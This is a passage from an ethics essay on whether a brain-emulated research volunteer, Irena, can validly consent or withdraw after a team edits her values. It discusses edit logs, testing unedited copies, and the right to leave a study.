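| Prudential mistake (Hawkins) | Yes*: nobody has shown that such edits lead to serious mistakes | Yes*: nobody has shown that such edits lead to serious mistakes | Yes*: nobody has shown that such edits lead to serious mistakes | Yes*: nobody has shown that such edits lead to serious mistakes |
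| Voluntary consent (Bromwich and Millum) | Probably not*: the team manipulated her in secret | Probably not*: the team manipulated her in secret | Probably not*: the team manipulated her in secret | Yes*: nobody deceived her |

Pugh's account rejects the smallest of the secret edits but accepts a larger one, just as it is more favourable to the thrifty teacher if his injury has destroyed all his thrift. A head injury has such effects by chance, but a research team that knew how assessors worked could add the endorsement on purpose, to remove the unease that is the only outward sign that something is wrong. The team could also get round Gough's condition by leaving Irena able to resist the value but making it so important to her that she would hardly ever want to.

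These tests could also miss an aversion to reflection like Emma's. Suppose Irena could revise her new value if she thought it over, but felt a slight discomfort whenever she began. An assessor who tested only whether the value was fixed would find nothing wrong. It would be better to test the aversion, by asking Irena to spend half an hour making the best case for leaving the study. If Irena kept changing the subject, the assessor would have evidence that she could not resist the aversion.

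Hawkins's account accepts every edit because nobody has studied edited people. Researchers could get the evidence quickly with emulations by putting a hundred edited and a hundred unedited copies through the same study and comparing how their lives went. The edited copies would probably report less regret, especially if the edit had also changed their opinion of their priorities, so researchers would have to compare how much each group suffered as well. But the experiment would involve creating two hundred people and might harm some of them.

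The accounts that object to the endorsed edit depend on Irena's history, so they give whoever can establish that history some control over what happens to her. Under Toomey's rule she would lose the authority to decide, whereas Bromwich and Millum's condition would only stop the team from relying on her consent.

Irena's request for the edit involves two permissions, one for the team to change her and one for them to keep recording her thoughts. If she understood in January that the edit would make her want to stay, and agreed to the full two years on that basis, the team can rely on that agreement. Her agreement in June adds little, because she would have given it anyway. But if she asked for the edit only because she wanted to enjoy volunteering at a library, and nobody told her that it would affect the study, then she gave permission for the edit but not for its effect on her consent.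 She would be in much the same position as Victor, who agreed to an implant but not to losing interest in music.

It is hard to know in advance what having different priorities would be like. Before deciding, an emulated person could talk to an edited copy of herself. But that copy would have to live with the edit, and before the copying she could not say which of the two she would be. She should therefore agree to the trial only if she would accept being either of them.

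### What a log of the edit would show

Clinicians seldom have a record of how a patient's values changed, but an emulation's operator could keep a log of who changed what and when. The log would show whether someone had interfered with Irena's values or she had simply changed her mind about research. It could also show that the people who asked for her consent had made the edit, which is the evidence needed to enforce a rule against relying on such consent.

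A log would record changes to software, not changes to values. An entry might show that an engineer altered 40,000 connection strengths by an average of 3 per cent, but somebody would still have to work out what that did to Irena's priorities. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so such an entry would be very hard to interpret for a long time. The engineer's stated purpose would help, but it could be wrong or dishonest.

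The team also has a motive to leave things out of the log, so an independent body could hold it, and Irena should be able to read it. The rights proposed in the Gizmodo article include full access to one's own source code. They also include a right to conceal one's mental states, so the log should record changes to her mind but not everything she thinks.

Even a complete log would establish only what caused Irena's new priority, which does not settle whether it is authentic.

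### What an unedited copy would show

An unedited copy could provide evidence unavailable from any patient's family. If the team had stored a copy of Irena just before the edit, an assessor could start it up, give it the same information as Irena and ask whether it wanted to continue. The copy would have the memories, intelligence and habits of thought that Irena had before the edit, so if its answer differed from hers, the edit would probably be the cause.

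Irena also differs from the stored copy in having lived through more of the study. She may have learned that its results helped people with dementia, or that being recorded was less unpleasant than she had feared. If the copy refuses, the assessor should tell it what Irena has learned and ask again. Alternatively, the assessor could copy Irena as she is now and reverse the edit in the copy. That copy would remember the whole study, but its memories might be more positive because they formed while it cared more about research.

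An assessor also needs more than one conversation when the decision is close. Suppose the unedited copy would agree to continue on 40 days out of 100, depending on its mood and how the assessor put the question, and Irena on 60. If the assessor asked each once, she would get a yes from Irena and a no from the copy 36 per cent of the time. She would get the same answers 25 per cent of the time if the edit had done nothing and each would say yes on half of all days, so one pair of answers would tell her very little. If the edit had raised the figure from 5 days to 95, she would get that pair about 90 per cent of the time, and a single conversation with each would be fairly convincing.

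Whoever asks the questions could influence both Irena's answer and the copy's. OpenMind finds that Emma does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. A research team could similarly search for the state in which Irena is most likely to agree. An independent assessor should question Irena and the copy under the same conditions. The assessor should also tell the copy truthfully what will happen to it afterwards, since a copy that expects deletion may answer differently.

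If Irena's stored copy says no, the assessor has good evidence that the edit changed her decision and that the team is benefiting from it. A refusal does not show that the copy's values are the authentic ones, because anyone who has changed her mind about something important would disagree with a copy stored before the change. The assessor would need to check the log to find out whether someone had edited Irena.

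A yes from the copy would be more useful to the team. It would suggest that Irena would have agreed to continue even if the team had not edited her. In that case, the edit made no difference to this decision, though the team still wronged her by making it.

The copy may also be a different person. Bradley and Saad describe the many Emmas as distinct persons. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) reports a distinction that Bostrom and Sandberg drew in 2008. An individual brain emulation behaves more like one particular brain than like any other, while a personal identity emulation continues the original person, either as the same person or as her surviving successor. An emulation could meet the first standard very well without meeting the second.

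If the copy is a different person, its refusal does not bind Irena, just as an identical twin's would not. If it is the same person, then one person has given two answers, and the fact that both are hers does not settle which to follow. Either way, the copy cannot withdraw on Irena's behalf, and it is better to treat it as a witness. Sandberg makes a similar point about trials, where copies of a person would be obvious witnesses because they know so much about one another.

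Questioning a copy also raises moral problems. Bradley and Saad think that OpenMind acts wrongly when it creates versions of Emma just to test her, and that deleting them plausibly wrongs them seriously. They also point out that backups reduce the number of people destroyed only by increasing the number created, and they ask what would guarantee that nobody ever deletes the backups. An assessor could reduce the harm by running Irena's copy for ten minutes and then returning it to its stored state. The copy would lose its memory of those ten minutes, and Sandberg suggests that such partial deaths do not seem as bad as ordinary ones. But somebody would still have to decide how long to store the copy, whether to start it again, and what to do if it asked not to be switched off.

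### Whether a wish to stop should count

Suppose that, a month after the edit, Irena says she wants to leave. In ordinary research, a volunteer may leave at any time without giving a reason. Honouring her request may seem inconsistent when the team is not allowed to rely on her agreement, because both come from the same altered priorities.

Consent and withdrawal do different things, however. Recording someone's thoughts wrongs her unless she has given valid consent. If her consent is invalid, the team must stop, whatever she says next. Her wish to leave doesn't have to meet the standard that her consent failed, because she is only asking the team to stop doing something it had no right to do.

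The team made research more important to Irena, so the edit is unlikely to have caused her wish to leave. Keeping her when she really wants to leave would also be much worse than letting her go when she would have preferred to stay. In the first case, the team goes on recording the thoughts of someone who objects, while in the second it loses a volunteer, who can ask to join another study.

The Mental Capacity Act treats agreement and refusal differently. When researchers include someone who cannot consent, they must withdraw her without delay if she shows in any way that she wants to leave. They may continue a treatment she was receiving in the study only if stopping it would put her health at significant risk. Nobody has decided whether the Act would cover an emulation, but its rule would suit Irena even if she lacks capacity to agree, as some accounts hold.

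An edit may itself cause the wish to leave. A rival laboratory might edit Irena to lose interest in the study so that she would join its own. The first team would still have to let her go, because nobody may keep a volunteer in research on the ground that she would have stayed under her old values. But the rival could not rely on her consent to join.

The argument is weaker when stopping would harm Irena. Leaving a study may only end the recording, but she may depend on the team's computers to run at all, so "stop" could also mean pausing or deleting her. The team can end the recording without further proof of what she wants, but it should not treat a request to leave as a request for deletion, which is irreversible. If she does ask for deletion, the direction of the edit no longer gives much reassurance, and an assessor would have to treat the request as a separate decision about her life.

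If she also wants her old priorities back, the team should restore them. If she wants to leave but prefers her new priorities, reversing the edit without her agreement would interfere with her a second time, much as operating on Beth against her will would. Chomanski adopts a definition under which a person is vulnerable to someone who alone can supply what she needs and is free to refuse it. Irena would be vulnerable to the team in this way if it held the only record of her earlier values and the only computer that could run her. She would be less vulnerable if independent organisations also held the record and could run her, because she could then leave without the team's help.

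These protections would fail after a locked edit. Irena could not act on a decision to leave, and she might never reach one, so an unlimited right to withdraw would not help her. The team's permission should therefore lapse after a fixed period unless someone independent finds that she could still refuse. Before the study, she could also list circumstances in which she would want to leave, such as a leak of her recordings, and the team would have to remove her if any of them occurred.

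A requested edit raises the opposite problem. Irena might have told the team in January to ignore her if she later asked to leave. Unlike a patient who agrees while well that doctors may override her later refusal, Irena has no illness that might mislead her, and her staying would mainly benefit other people. If in June she can understand the study and resist her own wishes, the team should follow what she says then.

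The study might also run ten copies of Irena at once. On Bradley and Saad's view they are ten people, so one copy's withdrawal would not withdraw the other nine. But they started with the same values and have had much the same experiences in the study, so when one asks to leave, the team should tell the others why and ask each of them again whether they want to continue.
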